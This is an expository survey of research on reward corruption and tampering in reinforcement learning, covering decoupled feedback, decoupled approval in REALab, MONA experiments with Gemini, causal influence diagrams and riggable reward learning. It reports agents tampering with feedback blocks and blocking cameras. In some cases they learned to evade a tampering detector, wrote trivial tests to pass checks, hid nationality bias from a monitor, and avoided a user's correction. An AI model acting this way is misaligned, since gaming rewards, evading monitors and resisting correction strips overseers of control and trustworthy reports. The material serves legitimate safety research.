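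Language models that answer mathematics questions are closer to the theory in this respect, because the verifier can read both the question and the answer. It may misjudge an answer, but it does not mistake it for a different one. When an agent reports on something it did elsewhere, the verifier has only the report, so it may mistake what the agent did for something else.

The quantiliser's guarantee also requires a world without traps and with few enough states for the agent to visit them all. A vault that learned by visiting every state would have to let the diamond be stolen in every possible way, and might not get it back. A trained predictor is useful because it generalises to situations it has never met, but the exploration does not cover those situations, and neither does the count of corrupt states.

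The corruption function must also stay fixed. An agent that edits its scoring program changes the function, unless the program's contents are part of the state. Including them keeps the function fixed but adds many states, a large share of which are corrupt.

The predictor's internal state may well distinguish the diamond from the picture. But to apply the limits on corruption, someone has to say which particular states are safe and how many of the rest could be corrupt. Nobody can do that for a list of unlabelled numbers inside a network. A trusted policy removes the need to count corrupt states, but the owner still needs to know whether a new plan leads to familiar situations or only to footage that looks like them.

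## Feedback about situations other than the current one

A household robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can learn the reward for being in the shower only by being there. It receives a false maximum reward there, and no reading taken in another room can contradict it. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues traced the failures of both the reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent to this arrangement, in which all the evidence about a state comes from that state, so a fault there corrupts all of it.

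The robot would do better if it could stand in the kitchen, where its sensors work, and ask its owner about the shower. This is *decoupled feedback*: feedback about a state or action other than the one the agent is currently in or taking. In the formal version, an agent in state $s$ no longer receives the reward $\hat R(s)$. It receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s')\rangle,$$

where $s'$ is a state drawn at random and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward reported for $s'$ while the agent is in $s$. The report is blank if nothing can be learned about $s'$ from $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report is blank except the one about the current state.

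Decoupling alone is not enough, because if every state could be corrupt, the agent could not distinguish a world with no corruption from one where all the reports are false in the same way, and the no-free-lunch theorem would still apply. Everitt and colleagues therefore keep their limit of at most $q$ corrupt states outside the safe ones, but they now count a state as corrupt if the agent receives any false report there, whichever state the report is about.

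Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Each pair below lists the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, with a dash for a blank.

| | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

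With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other pair would mean that both states had given false reports, and it knows that at most one can. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), the one pair that requires both readings to be wrong, so the reward of 1 observed in state 2 may be real or corrupted.

The decoupled agent succeeds here because its reports agree. If it had received (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 1) in state 2, it would know that one report was corrupt but not which one. To find out, it would need a report from a third state.

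### When the agent can recover the true reward

Call a state $s$ an observer of $s'$ if the agent can receive a report about $s'$ while in $s$. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time if it can travel between any two states and every state has either

- at least one safe observer, or
- more than $2q$ observers.

A report from a safe observer is correct by assumption. If a state has no safe observer, it has at least $2q+1$ observers, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. The remaining $q+1$ or more all report the true reward, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. With only $2q$ observers, the vote could be a tie.

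The agent still has to collect the reports, and wandering at random is enough. Let $D$ be the largest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the best route. The best route to $s$ takes at most $2D$ steps at least half the time, since otherwise its average would exceed $D$. An agent choosing among $|A|$ actions at random follows that route for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|A|^{2D}$. In each stretch of $2D$ steps it therefore has at least a $1/(2|A|^{2D})$ chance of reaching $s$, which gives an expected wait of at most $4D|A|^{2D}$ steps. It then needs $|S|$ visits on average before the random draw picks the particular $s'$ it wants to hear about. There are $|S|^2$ pairs of states, so it has all the reports after an expected

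$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

steps at most. This completes the proof, but the number is useless as a forecast. With four actions and $D = 10$, the factor $|A|^{2D}$ alone is about a trillion. An agent that planned its travels would need far less time.

Once the agent knows the true reward function, it faces an ordinary learning problem. The same Bayesian agent that could have nearly maximal regret in a CRMDP now has an average regret per step that falls to zero. This follows from comparing it with an agent that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs a standard algorithm whose average regret per step falls to zero in every environment. The Bayesian agent has, by definition, the lowest regret averaged over its prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some environment that its prior allows, its regret averaged over the prior would eventually exceed the other agent's, which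 contradicts that definition.

This is a much stronger guarantee than quantilising gives. With a thousand states, ten of them corrupt, the quantiliser's regret was bounded by 0.19 per step. With decoupled feedback, 21 observers for each state bring the long-run regret per step to zero, even if an adversary chooses which ten states to corrupt.

### Demonstrations, stories and careful evaluations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only observer of each state is the state itself. One observer is more than $2q$ only if $q$ is zero, so the theorem helps only when there is no corruption or when every state is safe.

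*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) gives the agent somewhat more information. A person who knows the true reward acts alongside the agent, and the agent infers the reward from the person's choices. If the owner steers the robot from the hall into the kitchen when the bathroom was equally close, the kitchen is probably worth at least as much as the bathroom. But these choices mainly give information about states a few steps away, so the agent may be able to learn about each state from only a few states.

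Researchers have disagreed about whether CIRL agents are vulnerable to corruption at all. Some argued that they are not, because the agent treats what it perceives only as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying it. Everitt and colleagues answered with a counterexample, which is easiest to follow with the household robot. There are two states, the kitchen and the shower. The robot can go to either one or wait, and if it waits in the shower, its owner can push it further in or pull it out. Whenever it waits there, it perceives a push, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen. Two explanations fit:

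- The owner wants the robot in the kitchen and is pulling it out, which works half the time. The robot's perception in the shower is faulty.
- The owner wants the robot in the shower and is pushing it in, which works half the time. The robot's perception is fine.

Both hypotheses predict the same perceptions and the same movements. In the kitchen, nothing the owner does affects where the robot goes next, so the owner's behaviour there reveals no preference. The robot can observe both states only from the shower. If it considers its perception more likely to be sound than faulty, it concludes that its owner wants it in the shower and stays there permanently. It then has the worst possible regret, even though it does not aim to corrupt its evidence.

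The example is fairly contrived, since the two explanations have to predict exactly the same odds and the kitchen has to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. But the argument from motive still fails, because an agent can be deceived even if it has no motive to deceive itself.

Stories give each situation more observers. An agent that learns values from novels, news reports and fairy tales can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. It might enter a corrupt state where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but the stories it hears elsewhere would outnumber them. This doesn't help if storytellers share a bias, because the agent then hears the same error everywhere. Everitt and colleagues restrict their claim to errors in the agent's senses and suggest different assumptions for biased sources.

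Occasional careful evaluation by a person, one form of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, can satisfy the other condition of the theorem. When the robot is back in the laboratory, an engineer can tell it the true reward for standing in the shower. If the laboratory is safe, one such report is enough for the robot to learn that reward, however many other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations can both overcome sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions. They expect agents with several sources of evidence to be safest, and compare them to people, who learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

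### Judging one action while taking another

Reports about randomly chosen states waste a supervisor's time, because the agent may never go near most of them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep the feedback on the agent's current state but separate the action the supervisor judges from the action the agent takes.

They use a model called the corrupt feedback MDP, which Kumar and colleagues developed together with REALab. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also submits a query $K_t$. The supervisor's true feedback is $\delta(S_t, K_t)$, and the agent receives

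$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1}, K_t, \delta(S_t,K_t)\big),$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. It depends on the new state $S_{t+1}$ because the action may already have interfered with the feedback by the time it arrives. The designer chooses what kind of feedback $\delta$ gives: a reward, say, or a demonstration of what to do.

Uesato and colleagues choose *approval* as the feedback. Approval is a number for how good an action is, including all its later consequences. Since the supervisor has already considered those consequences, the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. It can be *myopic*, favouring the action with the highest approval at each step.

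A myopic agent can still tamper. Suppose it can press a button that adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent always asks about the action it just took, pressing the button adds 10 to the rating for pressing it. One remedy is for a person to rate each action before the agent carries it out, so that tampering comes too late to affect its own rating. But the agent then has to wait for a person at every step. *Decoupled approval* avoids this wait by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy, carry out one and ask about the other.

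The guarantee covers corruption that adds an amount $c_{s'}$ depending on the new state $s'$ but not on the query. A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the feedback multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the change that makes the judged action $k$ more likely. On average, the update is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

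The corruption splits off as a separate product because $s'$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$. The last factor is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \sum_k\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

When the judged action is chosen separately from the action taken, the effect of corruption can be separated out, leaving the update the agent would make if nobody could tamper with anything. This separation is invalid when the agent is judged on the action it takes, and the corruption then pushes the policy towards whatever caused it.

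Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for useful work and 0 for pressing the button, pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives, and the agent currently does each half the time. With coupled feedback, work scores 1 and the button scores 10. With decoupled feedback, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Work then scores 6 and the button 5, so the difference is still 1. In a single pair of updates, however, work may score 1 and the button 10, so the corruption still makes learning noisier.

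Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, and proved that the differences between its learned values converge to the differences in approval. Q-learning updates its estimate only for the action it queries, and it queries some actions more often than others, so the updates must be weighted to compensate. Without this weighting, it can converge to tampering even though the feedback is decoupled.

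The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or know that it is possible. But decoupling only stops tampering from raising its own rating. If the supervisor mistakenly approves of pressing the button, the agent will press it.

### What happened in REALab

In REALab's Unlock Door task, an agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional room collecting small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The two movable blocks that store the agent's feedback are in the same room. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to them.

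| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, coupled approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
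| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. The agent with a secure reward channel had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The agent trained with decoupled policy gradients also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which is about what accidents alone would produce. This baseline is important because Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish deliberate interference from clumsiness.

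Most of the improvement over standard learning came with approval, before any decoupling. That comparison favors approval, because the approval scores came from a network already trained on the task with a secure reward. The supervisor in effect had the solution and could rate about 100 million steps. The comparison between coupled and decoupled approval is fairer, since both used the same supervisor. Decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. The two training runs of each approval agent differed by less than three percentage points. The difference in return, 13.4 versus 13.7, is too small to mean much.

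A more obvious remedy is to train a detector to stop episodes that involve tampering, but an agent can learn to evade it. A neural network trained on examples of tampering stopped 98% of episodes when the researchers tried it on a standard agent that it had not been trained on. An agent trained against this detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

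Decoupled approval would take more work with a human supervisor than these experiments suggest. People can't rate 100 million actions, and an action the agent doesn't take is harder to rate because the supervisor has to imagine what it would have led to.

### Approval without decoupling: MONA

The coupled approval agents in Unlock Door tampered in a particular way. They collected apples until their route happened to take them next to a block, and then picked it up or threw it. They did not set out to find one, because walking towards a block earned no approval by itself. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this property into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

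$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Later rewards do not count towards the action, so blocking a camera now to score twice later earns no credit for the later score. The feedback is not decoupled, because the overseer rates the action actually taken.

The toy world with the camera, called Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the agent can score a second time only if it blocks the camera first. Farquhar and colleagues computed the overseer's approval from a policy that does the task as intended. An agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in one box, and agents blocked the camera more as their horizons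 grew longer. When the researchers added noise to the approval, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without tampering, but they had to know what tampering looked like to choose it.

MONA training also worked on an agent that had already learned to block the camera every time. It replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as learning from scratch. Its success therefore doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover that blocking the camera works.

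Farquhar and colleagues ran two more experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was scored on those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then code that returned a constant. Under MONA, the score for the code did not influence how the model learned to write the tests. Its observed reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

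In the other test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. An honest model could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model trained with ordinary methods exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4.

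The hidden code returned when the researchers changed how they computed the approval. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and scored the resulting decision, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The model in training then learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone. Using a separate decision-maker did not prevent this, because the approval now depended on what the summary had caused, including the effects of its tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer before it is carried out.

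A real overseer is less reliable than one computed from the ideal policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. In the results released with the original work, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

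This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly did a single run per setting. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer would not recognise a hack.

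MONA does not prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step. In the programming test, for example, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Decoupled approval is designed to prevent this kind of tampering. Uesato and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents choose high-level actions, since one instruction may set off a long sequence of movements that includes tampering. MONA also makes agents unlikely to learn good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen, because they earn approval only for steps an overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake.

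### When the judge relies on the same camera

The learnability theorem depends on a limit on corruption, which Everitt and colleagues justify by assuming that sensory corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state the report is about. For example, an owner in the kitchen knows what happens to a robot in the shower, so the owner's report about the shower is reliable as long as nothing in the kitchen corrupts it.

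In the vault, the owner may be standing somewhere safe and still not know. Let $s_1$ be the situation with the diamond on its pedestal and $s_2$ the situation with the diamond gone and a picture in front of the camera. The true rewards are 1 and 0, but the footage is the same. Suppose everyone who judges these situations judges them from the footage. Then, for every state $s$ in which the agent might ask,

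$$\hat R_s(s_1) = \hat R_s(s_2).$$

At least one of the two reports is false, whatever the judges decide. A state counts as corrupt if the agent receives any false report there, so every state from which it can ask about both situations is corrupt. None of these states can be safe, and $q$ is at least as large as their number, so their number cannot exceed $2q$. Both conditions of the theorem therefore fail. Even a majority vote among a thousand judges would not correct the mistake, because all of them could report that the diamond is there.

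Decoupled approval fails for the same reason. Add to the feedback an error $b(s,k)$ that depends on the action being judged. The average update then contains the extra term

$$\mathbb E\big[b(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big],$$

which in general is not zero, because $b$ varies with $k$. Suppose guarding the diamond works nine times in ten and earns an approval of 0.9, while hanging the picture always produces perfect footage and earns 1. The agent learns to hang the picture, even if it always carries out an independently drawn action while the judges consider this one. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in this way *self-aggrandizing*. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect that weaker guarantees may survive if the agent rarely selects such actions.

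Asking the judge about a plan before acting on it doesn't solve this problem either. It ensures that the agent hasn't yet interfered with how the judge's feedback reaches it. But if the judge evaluates the plan from footage forecast by a predictor, and the plan would hide the empty pedestal behind a picture, the judge will already see the picture instead of the pedestal.

A judge who read a plain description of the plan, "hang a picture in front of the camera", would reject it at once. MONA relies on overseers who can understand the proposed step. The vault's owner could likewise refuse every plan too complicated to understand, but would lose most of the benefit of searching through plans that no person could have devised.

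The theorem does show what kind of evidence would help. A guard who opens the vault and looks at the pedestal is a safe observer in the full sense, because the guard's information does not come through the camera. One visit is enough to expose a theft that has already happened. But the guard cannot inspect the outcome of a plan that nobody has carried out, so the judge has only the forecast unless someone can get more information from the predictor itself.

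## Two kinds of tampering in causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem, made of nodes and arrows. It can sometimes show, without any numbers, whether an agent has anything to gain from tampering, which is useful to an owner who cannot check every plan. People first used influence diagrams to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system trained to maximise something will try to influence.

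### How to read a diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a program that recommends how many calories its user should eat in order to get fitter. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity. The program can't measure activity and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. Each variable becomes a node:

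- The square *decision node* is what the agent chooses, here the recommended intake.
- The diamond-shaped *utility node* is the quantity the agent maximises, here fitness.
- The round *chance nodes* are everything else: physical activity, the step count and the tracker's firmware.

Solid arrows stand for causal influence. They run from activity and intake to fitness, and from activity and firmware to the step count. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The only one here runs from the step count to the recommended intake, so the recommendation can depend on activity only as far as the step count reflects it. The arrows never form a loop.

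An MDP can be drawn the same way. The state $S_1$ and the action $A_1$ both point to the next state $S_2$, which points to the observed reward $\hat R_2$, and the pattern repeats at every step. A dotted arrow runs from each state to the action the agent takes there. The arrows show only what can affect what. A complete model also needs probabilities for the chance and utility nodes. Given these, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total utility.

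### The test for an instrumental goal

An *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can cause and that raises the quantity it optimises. Causal influence travels only along the arrows, so influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path leads from a decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$:

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U.$$

The path must run from the agent's decision to $X$ and from $X$ to its reward. The 2019 definition asked only whether the agent would benefit from controlling $X$. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that under this definition a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. An agent that opens and closes the vault's doors does wear out the hinges, but if no path leads from the hinges to its reward, the wear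 is only a side effect.

Their formal definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through $X$. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would have if the agent chose $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ had that value while the agent's actual decision affected everything else as usual. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative $d$ and some observation $o$ it might have made for which

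$$\mathbb E[U_{X_d}\mid o] \ne \mathbb E[U\mid o].$$

Suppose a system chooses which posts to show a user in order to maximise clicks, and $X$ is the user's opinions after reading them. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the number of clicks the posts it actually showed would get from a user whose opinions had been shaped by other posts. If this differs from the actual number of clicks, changing the user's opinions is part of how the system gets its clicks.

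The incentive requires a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision can't change $X$, so $X_d = X$. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ doesn't change $U$. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ and there is no incentive. Conversely, any diagram with such a path can be given parameters that create the incentive, for instance by making each node on the path copy the one before it. No test based only on the arrows could therefore rule out the incentive in more diagrams. The theorem covers a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy for an MDP counts as one.

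The path can also show why an agent would want to influence something. In the fitness example, every path from the step count to fitness runs through the program's recommendation. Inflating the step count would only lead the program to recommend the wrong intake, whereas better firmware would make its recommendations more accurate. In general, if every path from $X$ to utility passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only motive for influencing $X$ is to make $X$ more informative. That motive can still be harmful, since an agent might interrogate its user to learn what the user wants.

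A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one is present. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means only that $Y$ may depend on $X$, and the distribution of $Y$ may be the same for every value of $X$. For example, an agent whose scoring program already gives the maximum score in every state has no reason to edit it, even though the diagram contains the path that would allow such an incentive. The arrows also don't show which of two incentives is stronger.

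Ruling out a goal also depends on the diagram correctly leaving out arrows. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, so a diagram with no arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score would be wrong. As *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, the analysis describes the incentives in a given causal graph, so somebody has to supply the graph.

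*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, mentions an advantage of the method for trained networks: it can be applied without understanding the system's internal workings. It does assume that the system behaves as if it maximised the utility node, and experiments are needed to test whether trained networks do so.

### A reward function that the agent can change

In the ordinary MDP diagram, the reward function is a fixed rule and has no node. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues turn it into a variable. Let $\Theta^R_t$ stand for the settings of the implemented reward function at step $t$, such as the text of the vault's scoring program, and $\Theta^R_*$ for the settings that match the designer's intent. The observed and true rewards are then

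$$\hat R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*).$$

The next settings, $\Theta^R_2$, depend on the current ones, on the state and the agent's action, and on the intended settings, because the user corrects the program from time to time. Arrows therefore run into $\Theta^R_2$ from $\Theta^R_1$, $S_1$, $A_1$ and $\Theta^R_*$, and out of it to $\hat R_2$ and $\Theta^R_3$. The agent's first action now has two routes to the next reward:

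$$A_1 \to S_2 \to \hat R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to \hat R_2.$$

The route through $S_2$ is intended, since the owner cares about the state of the vault. The route through $\Theta^R_2$ gives the agent an incentive to tamper with the reward function.

The arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta^R_2$ also stands for legitimate influence, such as the agent letting in an engineer who has come to fix the program. The designer must therefore state the conditions under which the implemented reward function should come to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by breaking one of those conditions.

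Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld called rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step the true reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The observed reward is

$$\hat R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\,(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\,(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

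Each of the two settings is either $+1$ or $-1$ and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on a setting's tile, that setting flips. Because of a mistake by the designer, the settings initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds. A user stands on another tile, and if the agent goes there, the user sets both settings to their intended values. The conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the settings tiles.

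Suppose the environment contains one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can get all three into the goal area. Once everything is in place, it earns the following at each step.

| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
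| Sets both to +1 and brings everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward over a long enough episode will set both to $+1$ and collect everything. If it couldn't reach the settings tiles, it would still get more observed reward by avoiding the user than by accepting the correction. Avoiding the user is also tampering, even though it leaves the faulty program unchanged.

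### A sensor that the agent can fool

For observation tampering, suppose that nobody can edit the reward function but that it no longer has access to the state. It receives an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensor reading currently relates to the things that matter for the task. In the vault, $\Theta^O_t$ would include where the camera points and whether a picture hangs in front of it. The agent's action can change this relation, which again gives two routes to reward:

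$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to \hat R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to \hat R_2.$$

Guarding the diamond uses the route through $S_2$, and hanging the picture uses the route through $\Theta^O_2$.

In this version of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The settings tiles affect its view instead of its reward function. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the agent's view wherever it goes. Trying to add a fifth clears them all.

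The agent gets the most observed reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then walking to the goal area. If the grid contains one real diamond, the agent can observe a reward of up to 4 per step this way, compared with at most 1 without the fakes. Its true reward is zero because the real diamond hasn't moved.

The two diagrams look similar because in each the agent alters a relation that the designer took for granted. But the reward function is a program with a well-defined input, so anyone with a copy can run it on any input. The relation between the world and the sensor is much harder to query because its input is a situation in the world. So one remedy for reward function tampering, scoring predicted futures with the current reward function, does not by itself prevent observation tampering.

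### Where the line is hard to draw

A camera with a picture in front of it still works normally, so we have to look at how its reading relates to the features that matter for the task. Everitt and colleagues suggest a rough check, which is to imagine changing the feature a moment earlier and ask whether the reading would have changed too. For example, taking the diamond would change the frame if the camera had a clear view, but not if a picture were covering the lens.

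The answer is also no if the agent has only turned its head, and the camera with it, towards the door, so the designer has to name an intended range. The vault's owner might allow the camera to turn away but require the pedestal to be in view whenever the program awards a point. A mechanical arm that blocks both a thief and the lens would then be acceptable while the program awards no points. Another owner might choose a different range, and the diagram does not determine which is right.

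The diagram also depends on the modeller's choices. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that a modeller can usually split a node in two or merge two into one. Merging the state and the reward function's settings into one node gives an ordinary MDP. If the modeller treats the picture as part of $S_2$ instead of $\Theta^O_2$, guarding the diamond and faking it both follow the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to \hat R_2$, and the diagram no longer distinguishes them. To draw a diagram that does, the modeller must already have thought of the trick, at least in outline.

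An agent that shares its sensor with the reward function has some reason to keep the sensor accurate, because its observations also guide its actions, along paths such as $O_2 \to A_2 \to \hat R_3$. If it covers its view with fake diamonds, it may bump into obstacles it can no longer see. In the gridworld this reason is too weak to prevent tampering, because once the fakes are in place the agent only has to reach the goal area, and it can remember the way. This reason would be stronger if the agent had to keep reacting to events to earn its reward.

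If the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, the agent can corrupt the reward function's input without corrupting its own observations. Giving the reward function its own camera therefore strengthens the agent's motive to tamper with that camera, although the camera may be harder to reach.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem without separate nodes for the sensor and the program. The agent learns its reward function while it acts. A history $h$ is the full sequence of its actions and observations, and a *learning process* $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after that history. The agent maximises the reward it expects under whatever function it learns, so it may steer its learning towards a function that is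 easy to satisfy.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". What the child can achieve by choosing whom to ask depends on what it believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
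| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the environment $\mu$, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

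$$P(R\mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as it is when the parents answer independently. Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the child becomes certain of that career while this world is still possible, so "banker" would have to be the right answer in it. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and he says "doctor", then "doctor" would have to be the right answer in that world. They can't both be right, so the child isn't learning a fact about the environment.

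An agent can exploit an unriggable process too. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

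A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 9 is better than a doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

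Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small gridworld version, where the agent could collect the money or the stethoscope without asking either parent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It remained undecided between the careers and collected the money, for an expected reward of 4.9 by its own measure. Under the doctor's reward function, this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Like the agent that walks around the user in rocks and diamonds, it did better by its own measure if nobody corrected it.

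Armstrong and colleagues compare a riggable process to an incentive to tamper with feedback in the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. But riggability depends on probabilities as well as the diagram's arrows. All three cases have the same questions and the same rule for interpreting the answers, and differ only in the child's beliefs. The theory can therefore distinguish cases that would get the same result under the path test, but applying it requires knowing the agent's beliefs.

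Uninfluenceability also does not prevent observation tampering. Suppose the vault's reward function is fixed and scores the camera footage. The learning process is trivially uninfluenceable because there is nothing to learn, but the agent can still tamper with its observations by hanging a picture in front of the camera.

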